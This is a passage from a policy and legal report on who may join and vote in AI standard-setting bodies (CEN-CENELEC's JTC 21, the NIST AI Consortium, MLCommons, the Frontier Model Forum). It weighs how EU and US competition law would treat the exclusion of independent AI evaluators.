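JTC 21's Working Group 2 then drafted the new standard. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The draft of EN 18286 went out for public comment on October 30, 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki.

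Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), national bodies normally have 12 weeks to comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the Enquiry. JTC 21 must then decide what to do about each comment. The national bodies next have eight weeks for a Formal Vote on the final text. They can't attach conditions to their votes, and any that votes no must give reasons. The committee can skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive and it accepted no technical changes.

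ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the organizations' technical boards announced exceptional measures to speed up JTC 21's delayed AI standards. JTC 21 could publish a standard straight after a positive Enquiry vote, and small groups of experts who were already active would finish the most delayed drafts. The measures save months, but they also remove a stage at which an evaluator could persuade a national body to change its vote.

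CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14 through a Commission decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to reach the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. The standard took legal effect just under a year after the Enquiry opened and almost three and a half years after the first request.

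Companies don't have to meet Article 17 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* lists the late standards among the reasons.

The Commission checks a standard against a list of criteria before citing it. One criterion is that tests should be reproducible, which could be a problem for an evaluator whose results depend on skilled people drawing out a model's best performance. Another is that requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that criterion literally, but if the Commission applied it to the testing standards, it would be difficult to write a rule into them about which evaluators are good enough.

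### Who drafts and who votes

Working groups draft the standards. National bodies appoint the experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and organizations with observer status in JTC 21 can appoint experts too. A developer's employee and an evaluator's employee can therefore work in the same group with the same formal standing. Commission officials attend and explain the law but do not write the text.

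A draft then goes to JTC 21, where each country has one delegation. The chair seeks consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. A few objectors may therefore not be able to stop a draft. If consensus fails, the delegations can decide by majority, and the committee must record the opposition.

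CEN states that interested parties do not vote in the national ballots. Each national body is supposed to collect the views of industry, government and civil society in its country, usually through a national committee that follows the European committee's work. It should then cast a vote that reflects the balance of those views, or abstain if the groups cannot agree.

CEN and CENELEC weight votes differently. In CEN, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries voting yes must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. In CENELEC, a standard needs a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the weighted votes. The organization leading on a standard applies its own rule, and neither counts abstentions.

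The population rule gives large countries a good deal of power. Germany, France and Italy have over 40% of the population of the EU and its closest neighbors. If every country in that group voted, those three could block a standard under CEN's rule, while Germany and France alone would fall slightly short. A developer that wanted to stop a testing method might therefore need to persuade only three national committees.

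Since 2023, CEN-CENELEC has counted votes on standards requested by the Commission twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members only. These are broadly the national bodies of countries in the EU's single market. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes the change to Regulation 2022/2480, which amended the EU's law on standardization. Under the amendment, only national bodies may make the main decisions on requested standards, including whether to accept a request and whether to adopt the resulting standard.

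| All members | Blue-type members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adopted; every member must implement it |
| No | Yes | Adopted; Blue-type members must implement it, and so must any other member that voted yes |
| Yes | No | The technical board discusses it; without consensus, Blue-type members decide by weighted vote |
| No | No | Fails |

The Blue-type members therefore decide the outcome in every case. The British Standards Institution is still a member of CEN and can vote, but its vote no longer counts toward the total that decides the outcome. A British evaluator that works only through its national body can influence the drafting but little else.

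The amendment mainly targeted ETSI, the third standards body recognized in Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012). ETSI's members include companies, which can vote. In its 2022 standardization strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent whole groups of stakeholders. CEN and CENELEC already voted by country, so in those two bodies the amendment mostly took influence away from countries outside the single market.

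Voting by country makes it pointless to pack a meeting, as Allied did, but a company can still build influence more slowly. If it has offices in ten countries, it can try to join ten national committees, each of which will see one ordinary local participant. A small evaluator will usually manage to join only one. Preventing this imbalance therefore depends on how well each national body balances its committee, and CEN's rules let each country decide how to do that.

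### Three ways in for an evaluator

Experts usually join by applying to a national standards body, which appoints them to its national committee or to a JTC 21 working group. Fees and residence rules vary by country. DIN charges most participating organizations a yearly contribution, while the British Standards Institution does not charge its committee members. National bodies generally expect participants to have some presence in the country, so a US evaluator without a European office may have trouble finding a body that will accept it. Regulation 1025/2012 requires national bodies to make participation easier for small and medium-sized companies, for instance by lowering fees or letting them take part without becoming members.

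The second is to become a liaison organization, which has observer status. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the standardization process* (2024), the applicant sends in a form, the organizations' central office makes a preliminary assessment, and the committee's members vote on the application over four weeks. A successful applicant may appoint one observer to the committee and experts to its working groups, so it can help write a standard but cannot vote on it. A more senior status, partner organization, is open to European associations that represent a sector or a type of stakeholder. A single evaluator would not qualify, though an association of European evaluators might.

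An evaluator can also work through one of four organizations that the EU pays to represent interests with less money. These are known as Annex III organizations, after the part of the regulation that sets the criteria for them:

- Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small companies and receives about €1.65 million a year.
- ANEC represents consumers and receives about €1.37 million.
- ECOS represents environmental groups and receives about €833,000.
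- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers and receives about €366,000.

The amounts are the Commission's averages for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. SBS chairs Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning. A small commercial evaluator would fit best under SBS, but SBS also represents small AI developers, who may want cheaper and less frequent tests. These organizations do not vote either, but they may submit an opinion at the Formal Vote, according to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*.

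The StandICT.eu fellowship program has also paid over €7 million to more than 900 individual European experts, or less than €8,000 each on average. That may cover travel and a few weeks of work on a standard, which takes years to develop.

At least one organization close to this report's definition of an evaluator already takes part in JTC 21. The Commission names Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias, among the civil society groups active there.

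### Two counts of who takes part

CEN-CENELEC does not publish a list of JTC 21's participants and their employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, worked out their affiliations for a January 2025 report. By its count, 55% of 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

The Commission, by contrast, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Its figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group led by ETUC sent the experts in March 2025, which asked about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent.

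Both counts could be roughly right. A self-employed consultant could call himself independent in a questionnaire, and a campaign group could reasonably count him under consultancies. With 143 people and a 55% share, reclassifying seven or eight would reverse the majority. The questionnaire results also depend on who chose to answer, and they are on a platform that outsiders cannot open. Corporate Europe Observatory was arguing a case and had no official list to check its count against. Neither count measures the hours people put in, which probably matter more than the number of people, and neither has a category for evaluators.

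The Commission also argued that a large role for industry is reasonable because companies are the main users of the standards, and because turning a law into technical specifications takes people who know the technology. The point about expertise is fair, but it supports including evaluators at least as strongly, since they know how to test AI systems and will have to work with whatever the standard prescribes.

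### What the regulation requires, and attempts to change it

Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012 requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, including small companies, consumers, and environmental and social groups. This duty applies from the proposal of a standard to its revision. The article sets no quotas, gives no organization a right to a seat, and does not mention testing companies. For AI, the Commission also requires a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have carried out the duty.

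In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including balanced membership and published affiliations and minutes. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose them.

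The Commission had told the group in January that transparency is a key principle of the standards bodies and part of their code of conduct (European Commission, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). Under that code, participants also agree not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no documents showing whom the experts work for. It also argued that the 2024 judgment covers only standards already cited in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes can remain confidential.

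Its best argument concerned conflicts of interest. Members of a Commission expert group must declare that they have none. Applied to JTC 21, that rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and most of the technical knowledge with them. It would presumably also exclude many evaluators, who earn money from the tests under discussion. But the argument does not apply to disclosure, because a committee can have members with interests and still publish a list of them.

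In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and participants. She also asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), her decision of November 25 found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions, which bind neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC.

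The Commission announced in May 2025 that it planned to revise the regulation in 2026, and published an evaluation of it in June 2025. Until a revision becomes law, the 2012 text, as amended in 2022, continues to apply. It only encourages participation, so an evaluator who wants more than that has to rely on competition law.

### What the Horizontal Guidelines ask of a standards body

The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation among competitors. The guidelines do not bind courts, but companies rely on them heavily. Under them, a standardization agreement normally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions.

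**Unrestricted participation** requires that all competitors in the markets a standard affects be able to take part in choosing it, and that the standards body allocate voting rights by objective and non-discriminatory procedures. Whether evaluators count as competitors depends on which market the standard affects. EN 18286 mainly affects companies that sell AI systems, so an evaluator would have an interest in the standard but would not be a competitor. A standard that prescribes how to test robustness affects the market for tests, where evaluators compete and must therefore be able to take part.

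The guidelines require a transparent procedure, in which stakeholders can inform themselves in good time about upcoming, current and finished work at each stage. JTC 21 has a website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and a public comment stage. But its minutes and working drafts are closed to outsiders, so anyone not in a working group learns about a choice of method mainly when the finished draft comes out for comment. These arrangements probably satisfy the guidelines, though not by a wide margin.

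The AI Act's harmonised standards are formally voluntary, because companies can meet the Act's requirements in other ways. For some biometric systems, however, a company may assess its own system only if it applies the standards. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to do so.

Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms apply to access to the standard and to any patents needed to follow it. Since the 2024 judgment, anyone can ask the Commission for the text of a cited standard.

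A body that fails one of these conditions has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission would then look at the actual effects, including the market shares of products based on the standard and whether rival standards exist.

The guidelines also accept limited participation in some circumstances. It may do no harm if several standards compete and the industry does not need a single one, or if the members could not have agreed on any standard without limiting their number. A temporary restriction can be acceptable to speed up progress, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones. Keeping outsiders informed and consulting them reduces the risk. The small drafting groups of October 2025 fit this description fairly well, since the wider committee and the public still see the result. A body also need not admit every competitor if it has a recognized procedure for representing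 their interests collectively, such as the national delegations of CEN and CENELEC.

Other conduct is unlikely to escape Article 101. If competitors use a standard as part of a wider plan to exclude others, the guidelines treat this as a restriction by object, which means that nobody has to prove its effects. One example is an association that sets a standard and pressures third parties not to sell products that do not comply. Another is a group of established producers who collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard.

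Under the passage most relevant to evaluators, an agreement that gives certain bodies the exclusive right to test compliance with a standard goes beyond what is needed to define the standard and may restrict competition. Exclusivity may be justifiable for a limited period, for example to let a testing body recover high start-up costs. If developers agreed on a cyber test and allowed only one firm to run it, that firm's rivals could rely on this passage almost as written.

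### EMC Development: a cement producer left out

The leading case on capture of a European standard involves EMC Development, a Swedish company with a process for making cement with a smaller share of Portland cement, the usual and most expensive ingredient. CEN's standard for common cements, EN 197-1, defined them largely by their ingredients rather than their performance. EMC's product did not match the compositions in the standard, so the company could not use the standard to get the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

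In 2002 EMC complained to the Commission that the Portland cement producers had dominated the committee and used the standard to keep a competitor out. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005. It considered the procedure open, non-discriminatory and transparent. It also did not regard the standard as binding, because a producer whose product was not covered by a standard could seek the CE mark through a European technical approval instead.

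The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the Commission's rejection of EMC's complaint in *EMC Development v. Commission* (2010), using an earlier version of the Horizontal Guidelines as its benchmark. The Court of Justice dismissed a further appeal in 2011. When the Commission rejects a complaint, the judges mainly check whether it got the facts or the law wrong or made a manifest error in assessing them. The General Court therefore did not hold a trial on whether the producers had conspired, and EMC had to show more than that another conclusion was possible.

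The presence of many interested producers therefore proved little. They worked through national delegations, and EMC could not show that they had corrupted the process. The reasoning on voluntariness is less convincing, because technical approval can be a legal alternative to the standard and still be a poor one commercially. It takes time and money that competitors covered by the standard do not have to spend, and a cautious builder may still prefer the familiar standard.

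Suppose JTC 21 chose an automated test for robustness and left out an evaluator's method, which uses human specialists. The evaluator would probably lose a competition case, as EMC did, because it could have applied to take part through a national body and commented during the Enquiry, and its customers could still use its results to argue that they comply with the Act. Its case would be stronger if a national body had refused to appoint its experts while accepting a developer's, or if authorities in practice accepted only the standard. In the second situation, the fault might lie more with the authorities than with the members.

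### The same complaint in the United States

EMC's complaint resembles Carlon's in *Allied Tube*, since both companies offered a substitute for an established material and blamed its producers. But Carlon could show a jury that its rivals had bought votes, while EMC could point mainly to the producers' interests and their seats on the committee. A US court would probably have dismissed EMC's complaint too. The judges in *Golden Bridge* accepted that each member may have its own selfish reason to leave a technology out, and in *NSS Labs* Freeman gave weight to the fact that the standard was voluntary, much as the General Court did.

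The US Act of 2004 makes balance of interests a condition of protection, whereas the test in the EU's guidelines is whether everyone could take part and whether the voting rules are objective. A body that met the European test could therefore still lose the American protection if most of its members were developers.

European law is stricter than US law, at least on paper, when established producers collude to keep a technology out. The guidelines classify this as a restriction by object, the nearest European equivalent of the per se rule, although the companies can try to justify it by its benefits. US courts have been reluctant to apply the per se rule to standard-setting. An evaluator would still have to prove the collusion, and TruePosition's first complaint and Golden Bridge's evidence both fell short on that point.

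Evidence is harder to get in Europe than in the United States. A US plaintiff that survives a motion to dismiss can demand its opponents' emails and may recover three times its loss. A complainant to the European Commission depends on the Commission to investigate, and the Commission can choose which complaints to prioritize. EMC finally lost more than eight years after it complained. An evaluator can also sue in a national court, where it can recover its actual loss with interest and ask the judge to order disclosure of evidence, though disclosure is usually narrower than in the United States.

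As in the United States, an excluded evaluator would probably have its strongest case if developers jointly refused to hire anyone whose method was not in the standard. Such a refusal would look much like the guidelines' example of pressure on those who do not comply.

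## Who may join and vote in three AI consortia: NIST, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

European standards bodies give the final vote to countries, while the American groups that AI evaluators deal with have more varied rules. A government agency picks the members of the NIST AI Consortium. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, sells most companies a membership that includes a vote. The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers of the most capable models. An evaluator may therefore be able to join one group with a vote, join another without one, and be ineligible for the third.

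### How NIST selects members

NIST founded its consortium in November 2023 to work on measuring and testing AI. Its notice inviting applications, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), opened membership to any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants sent a letter of interest describing the role they wanted, their expertise, and the products, services or data they would bring. NIST asked them to leave out proprietary information because it would not treat the letters as confidential, so an evaluator with a secret testing method had to apply without explaining it.

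An organization that NIST selects signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The laboratory can contribute staff and facilities, but federal law does not let it pay the other party. NIST's notices list no membership fee. The main burden on members is staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than a ten-person nonprofit.

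NIST said it would take complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Taken literally, this means an applicant would fail only if it applied late or sent an incomplete letter. But NIST did not say how many places there were, and its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) told applicants that they would hear whether NIST had "selected or declined" them. NIST received over 600 letters in the 75 days organizations had to apply. The consortium had more than 200 members by February 8, 2024, and later more than 280. Roughly 300 applicants therefore never joined, though some of them may have sent incomplete letters or refused to sign the agreement.

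Evaluators were well represented in the first round. The initial list from NIST (2024) includes METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI and SaferAI, as well as the algorithm auditors BABL AI and ORCAA. It also includes MLCommons, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, so developers were represented both directly and through the Forum, their own association. In a welcoming statement that NIST published, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said she was excited to support the consortium's work on evaluation science.

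### The consortium's new name and aims

In 2025 the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On May 29, 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the renaming as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. NIST said the consortium would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of AI developed in the United States.

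The NIST consortium has six task groups. The one that matters most to evaluators writes a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A zero draft is a thorough first version of a standard, which NIST gives to private standards bodies to finish. Another group looks for gaps and open questions in evaluation methods, and a third writes templates for documenting data, models, systems and tests. The other three work on labeling data for risk assessment, on the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, and on chemical and biological security.

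NIST also reopened applications. It accepts letters at any time and expects to review them about twice a year, according to the notice that announced the change (NIST, 2026). In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply but excludes individuals. It also says it will screen and verify every applicant under its "internal processes and procedures". NIST has therefore kept the first-come rule but added a check whose criteria applicants cannot see.

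NIST has also changed the list of expertise it wants. In 2023 the list included AI safety, red teaming, fairness and trustworthy AI. By October 2026 NIST had dropped all four and reworded the application page to refer to "super intelligence" almost throughout. The list still includes governance and test and evaluation methods, and NIST has added "security vulnerabilities". An auditor that specializes in detecting discrimination would have more trouble describing itself in these terms than a firm that tests models for cyberattack skills, which can still do so easily.

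The membership has shifted in the same direction, though the reasons are uncertain. NIST's list, updated on October 20, 2026, has about 190 entries. METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI and SaferAI are still there, and Irregular and Gray Swan, two AI security companies, have been added. BABL AI, ORCAA, ForHumanity and Humane Intelligence, four members from 2024 that work on auditing and testing, are gone. Existing members did not have to reapply, but had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms. Any of the four may have declined to sign, so their absence does not show that NIST removed them.

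### No vote, and little to say in public

NIST's published rules do not mention votes. Members contribute expertise and tools, and NIST warns that it may not use everything they offer. Enrolling extra members, as Allied did before the vote on plastic conduit, would therefore gain a developer nothing. But evaluators also lack the kind of veto that AMTSO's bylaws give testers, so they depend on persuading NIST's staff and the other members of a task group.

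Participation in the NIST group matters more because the zero draft goes to a private standards body, whose members vote under its own rules. An evaluator might belong to the NIST group but have no vote in the standards body, or the reverse. The draft does not bind the standards body, but committees tend to edit the text they have, so someone would have to propose any method the draft leaves out.

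Membership also has limited value as a credential. The amended agreement gives members one approved statement about their participation, which includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate or endorse products. Members may share NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST any opinion article for review and clearance before publishing it. This presumably means articles about the consortium. An evaluator that publishes critical findings should still have a lawyer read the agreement before signing, because its customers are paying for its independence.

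These limits reduce the harm of being left out. An evaluator that is refused membership loses useful contacts and influence over drafts, but its rivals cannot advertise NIST's approval, and the consortium's rules do not stop developers from hiring it.

### What a refused applicant can do about an agency

A rejected evaluator cannot sue NIST under the Sherman Act, because federal antitrust law does not apply to federal agencies. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Postal Service in *Flamingo Industries* (2004). A suit against a developer that had urged NIST to refuse the evaluator would probably fail too, because the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects requests to the government. The doctrine did not protect Allied's votes in a private association.

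An excluded evaluator's remaining option is the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or breaks a statute. The evaluator would have a reasonable argument if NIST had rejected its complete letter and then admitted a similar organization that applied later, contrary to the first-come rule. It could also cite the statute behind these agreements, which requires federal laboratories to give special consideration to small businesses.

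NIST would answer that it has discretion to choose its research partners, and courts do not review decisions that a statute leaves entirely to an agency. The invitation supports NIST's position because it offers a chance to apply and does not promise a place. Even if the evaluator won, the court would probably order NIST to decide again, and NIST could refuse again with better reasons. NIST's published rules do not provide for an internal appeal. Applying again is free, so most refused applicants will sensibly reapply and ask NIST what was wrong with the first letter.

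### MLCommons: who pays and who votes

MLCommons has more than 125 members and is best known for benchmarks that measure how fast computers run AI. It also publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots and similar systems. According to MLCommons' *Our Members*, companies, researchers, nonprofits, governments and individuals can join "on a non-discriminatory basis". That is a firmer commitment than NIST makes, but it covers only admission, and members do not all get the same rights.

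MLCommons' *Get Involved* set out the main classes in October 2025:

| Member | Yearly dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| Nonprofit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No |
| Nonprofit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |
| Company or nonprofit with fewer than 10 employees | Free | No |
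| University faculty member | Free | Yes, after six months as an individual member |
| Other individual | Free | No |

Members that pay dues also pay an initiation fee equal to their dues when they join. Joining a free, non-voting class requires the board's approval. There is also a cheaper class for nonprofits and government bodies that are large but less than five years old, and one for companies interested only in cars.

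Suppose two evaluators, a company and a nonprofit, each have 30 employees and run the same tests. Both pay $36,000 in the first year and $18,000 a year after that, but only the company can vote. A professor who studies the same tests pays nothing and can vote after six months. A company with eight employees also pays nothing, but it can vote only if it grows to ten employees and starts paying.

There seems to be no good reason to deny the vote to nonprofits that pay full dues. MLCommons may have wanted the companies that use its hardware benchmarks to keep control, which would have made sense when those benchmarks were its main product. Safety testing is different because several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits. AMTSO's revenue-based definition of a tester has a similar flaw.

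The vote matters mainly for choosing who runs MLCommons. According to an older copy of MLCommons' *Get Involved*, representatives of voting members can elect the board of directors and run for seats on it. MLCommons' *Join Our Community* adds that they can chair working groups. Since the board approves applications for the free membership classes, voting members indirectly decide whether the smallest evaluators get in.

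MLCommons offers two ways to take part without a vote. Anyone can become an affiliate, which gives access to open working groups and benchmark files, but only as a "silent" participant. The second way is more useful to an evaluator, who could help design the AILuminate safety benchmark for free because its working group does not require membership. Some other groups do require it, and a company would have to join MLCommons in some form to work on the benchmark for training speed.

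This access is valuable, but it can be lost. A nonprofit can argue about test design in the working group every week and still have no say in electing the board, which might close the group to nonmembers or stop funding the benchmark. If MLCommons refused an evaluator's application, its public promise of non-discrimination would be a good starting point for a complaint. But its membership pages do not offer an appeal, and whether the promise is enforceable would depend on the bylaws and on contract law.

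### How MLCommons made AILuminate

The benchmark tests how well an AI system resists prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) describes 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. The system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Buyers who know little about AI can understand such a grade, so developers have an interest in how the benchmark sets it.

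MLCommons released version 0.5 of its benchmark in 2024. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, a 2025 paper on how benchmarks mislead their users, that version followed many of the best practices of its time. But while preparing a benchmark for real use, its developers found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. They listed the problems and, where they could, fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0, named AILuminate. They kept finding ways for the benchmark to fail over the following months, and the paper records these even where nobody had a solution.

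Mattson and colleagues list affiliations with Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm, with universities on several continents, and with organizations that test AI, such as PRISM Eval. They also list the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers and evaluators can evidently build a safety test together, even when it will grade the developers' own products.

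However, a list of authors does not show whose views prevailed. It could include both someone who wrote a few test prompts and someone who chose the grading scale. To judge MLCommons's fairness, an evaluator would need to know who set the boundary between Very Good and Excellent, and whether any of those people worked for a company whose system was about to be graded.

MLCommons has a more formal process for MLPerf, its speed benchmarks. The results are overseen by a review committee that includes the chairs of the relevant working groups, the executive director, the president of the board and a representative of every organization that submitted a result. Companies therefore review their rivals' scores and have good reason to look for mistakes. The rules limit what a company can gain by placing several people or subsidiaries on the committee. An evaluator that submits no results does not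 qualify for a submitter's seat. This suits a contest between chip makers, but a safety benchmark with the same committee would leave out the people most likely to say that all the scores are too generous.

### How a notification reduces damages from triple to actual

MLCommons brings together competing companies, so an excluded rival might sue it and its members. MLCommons has limited what such a suit could cost by notifying the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the original version of the law in 1984, when it feared that antitrust suits were discouraging companies from doing research together. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards development organizations in 2004.

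The process has four steps:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the venture tells the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission who its members are and what it plans to do.
2. The government publishes a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal, so that outsiders learn of the venture.
3. The venture files an update within 90 days whenever its membership changes.
4. If someone later wins a suit over conduct that the notification covers, the court awards the actual loss, with interest and legal costs, rather than three times the loss.

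The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) is a typical third step, an update on MLCommons's membership. On February 26, 2025, MLCommons reported that two companies and three individuals had joined, including the San Francisco company Secludy, and that three companies had left, including Calvin Risk of Switzerland. It added that its plans had not changed and that membership remained open. The notice appeared on March 18 and gives September 15, 2020 as the date of the original notification. MLCommons filed another notification in January 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026).

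Congress offered joint ventures protection from triple damages in exchange for disclosing their members and purpose. Triple damages encourage victims to sue over secret agreements, which are hard to discover. A venture that discloses this information is easier to watch, so the extra deterrent is less necessary. The threat of triple damages can also discourage companies from useful joint work, as Allied had argued about standards.

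Reduced damages would have cut Carlon's $11.4 million award for Allied's packed meeting to $3.8 million plus interest and costs. But Allied would have had trouble bringing its conduct within a notification, because it would have had to tell the government that it planned to fill the meeting with paid voters. AI developers who notified the government of a joint research project on cyber tests and then agreed to boycott an evaluator would have the same problem.

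Filing does not amount to approval. The government can still sue, a court can still order the venture to change its rules, and the venture is still liable for the full loss it caused. The Act also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to any joint venture it covers, whether or not the venture has filed.

In its notice, MLCommons describes a group research project and does not call itself a standards development organization. That distinction may help a consortium of developers, because a research venture can qualify under the Act even if every member is a developer. A standards development organization qualifies only if it has a balance of interests, the requirement on which the Justice Department had challenged AMTSO. The Act also protects a research venture's members, but it does not automatically protect the members of a standards development organization.

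An evaluator thinking of suing such a venture should therefore look up its notices first. They list the members and show roughly what the venture has told the government it does, both of which are useful in a complaint. They do not show who applied and was refused, or who votes. Reduced damages also make it harder to find a lawyer who will work for a share of the award, although the Act lets a winning plaintiff recover legal costs.

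### The Frontier Model Forum: developers only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders' announcement required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to the models' safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, including through joint projects.

The first condition excludes every organization that only tests models, however skilled or independent it is, and even if it offers to pay. It also excludes most AI companies, because the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a company whose best model only matched its rivals'. The Forum presumably reads it less strictly, and the announcement left the Forum to define the term.

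The second condition also leaves room for judgment. Companies disagree about what a strong commitment to safety involves, and the announcement did not name an outside body to settle the question or describe how a rejected company could appeal. The existing members therefore have wide discretion over which competitors to admit. A rejected developer would have a more natural antitrust complaint than a rejected evaluator, because it competes directly with the companies that kept it out.

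The founders planned an executive board to lead the Forum and an advisory board, with members from varied backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. An outsider could serve as an adviser under that plan, but the companies that fund and run the Forum would not have to follow the advice. Outside experts can also apply for grants from a fund of more than $10 million, which the Forum and several philanthropic partners announced in October 2023 for independent research on AI safety, including new ways of testing models. The fund is useful support for a field short of money, but it makes evaluators recipients of developers' grants without giving them a part in the Forum's decisions.

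### Arguments for and against keeping evaluators out

The best argument for a developers-only group is that its members can speak freely. A developer that finds a new way around its own safeguards may want to warn its competitors before anyone else hears of it. It will be more willing to do so among six companies that face the same problem than in front of organizations that publish critical reports. Developers also know things about training and running these models that outsiders can only guess at.

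Evaluators also have interests. A standard that requires an outside test every three months creates paid work for them, so an evaluator with a vote may favor more testing than safety requires, just as a developer may favor less. A small group whose members have similar problems can also usually finish a document faster than a large one in which half the members sell services to the rest.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for excluding evaluators than it first appears, because developers already trust some outsiders with sensitive material. METR, Irregular and other evaluators test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. The Forum could admit evaluators to certain projects and share information about live vulnerabilities only within a smaller group. Evaluators have a financial interest, but so do developers, who pay for the tests and suffer when the results are bad.

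The stronger objection is that the Forum's members can write down a practice that suits them, publish it as the industry's view and recommend it to others. The Forum did suggest that NIST use the Forum's reports for the planned testing standard. In a group that also included non-developers, someone might have objected that a cheap automated test misses what a skilled human attacker would find, but developers all save money by not raising this.

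The Forum's members are also the evaluators' most important customers. Perhaps half a dozen companies have the most capable systems, and most of them belong to the Forum. If they treated a Forum report as the minimum for any outside test, an evaluator who disagreed with it would have few other potential clients.

None of this makes the Forum's membership rule unlawful in the United States. Trade associations commonly admit only companies in their own trade, and under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* the per se rule would not apply to an exclusion unless the group had market power or controlled something essential. Discussing research without evaluators is far from that kind of exclusion, but deciding which evaluators every member will hire would be much closer to it. The Forum's composition would then be evidence against it, because no one involved in the decision had an interest in the excluded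 firms.

Under European law, the first question would be whether competitors could take part in setting the standard. If the Forum set a standard for how developers secure their models, excluding smaller developers would therefore be a bigger legal problem than excluding evaluators. For a standard on testing methods, the Forum could reduce its legal risk by consulting evaluators throughout the drafting and publishing their comments.

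A body can let developers share sensitive findings without also deciding how outsiders test those developers. Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### A proposal to put both groups in one consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organization that would include both developers and evaluators from the start. It would coordinate evaluations and produce standards for risks large enough to affect nations, financial systems or supply chains. Two of the paper's many authors worked for Apollo Research and SaferAI, so evaluators had some influence on the plan.

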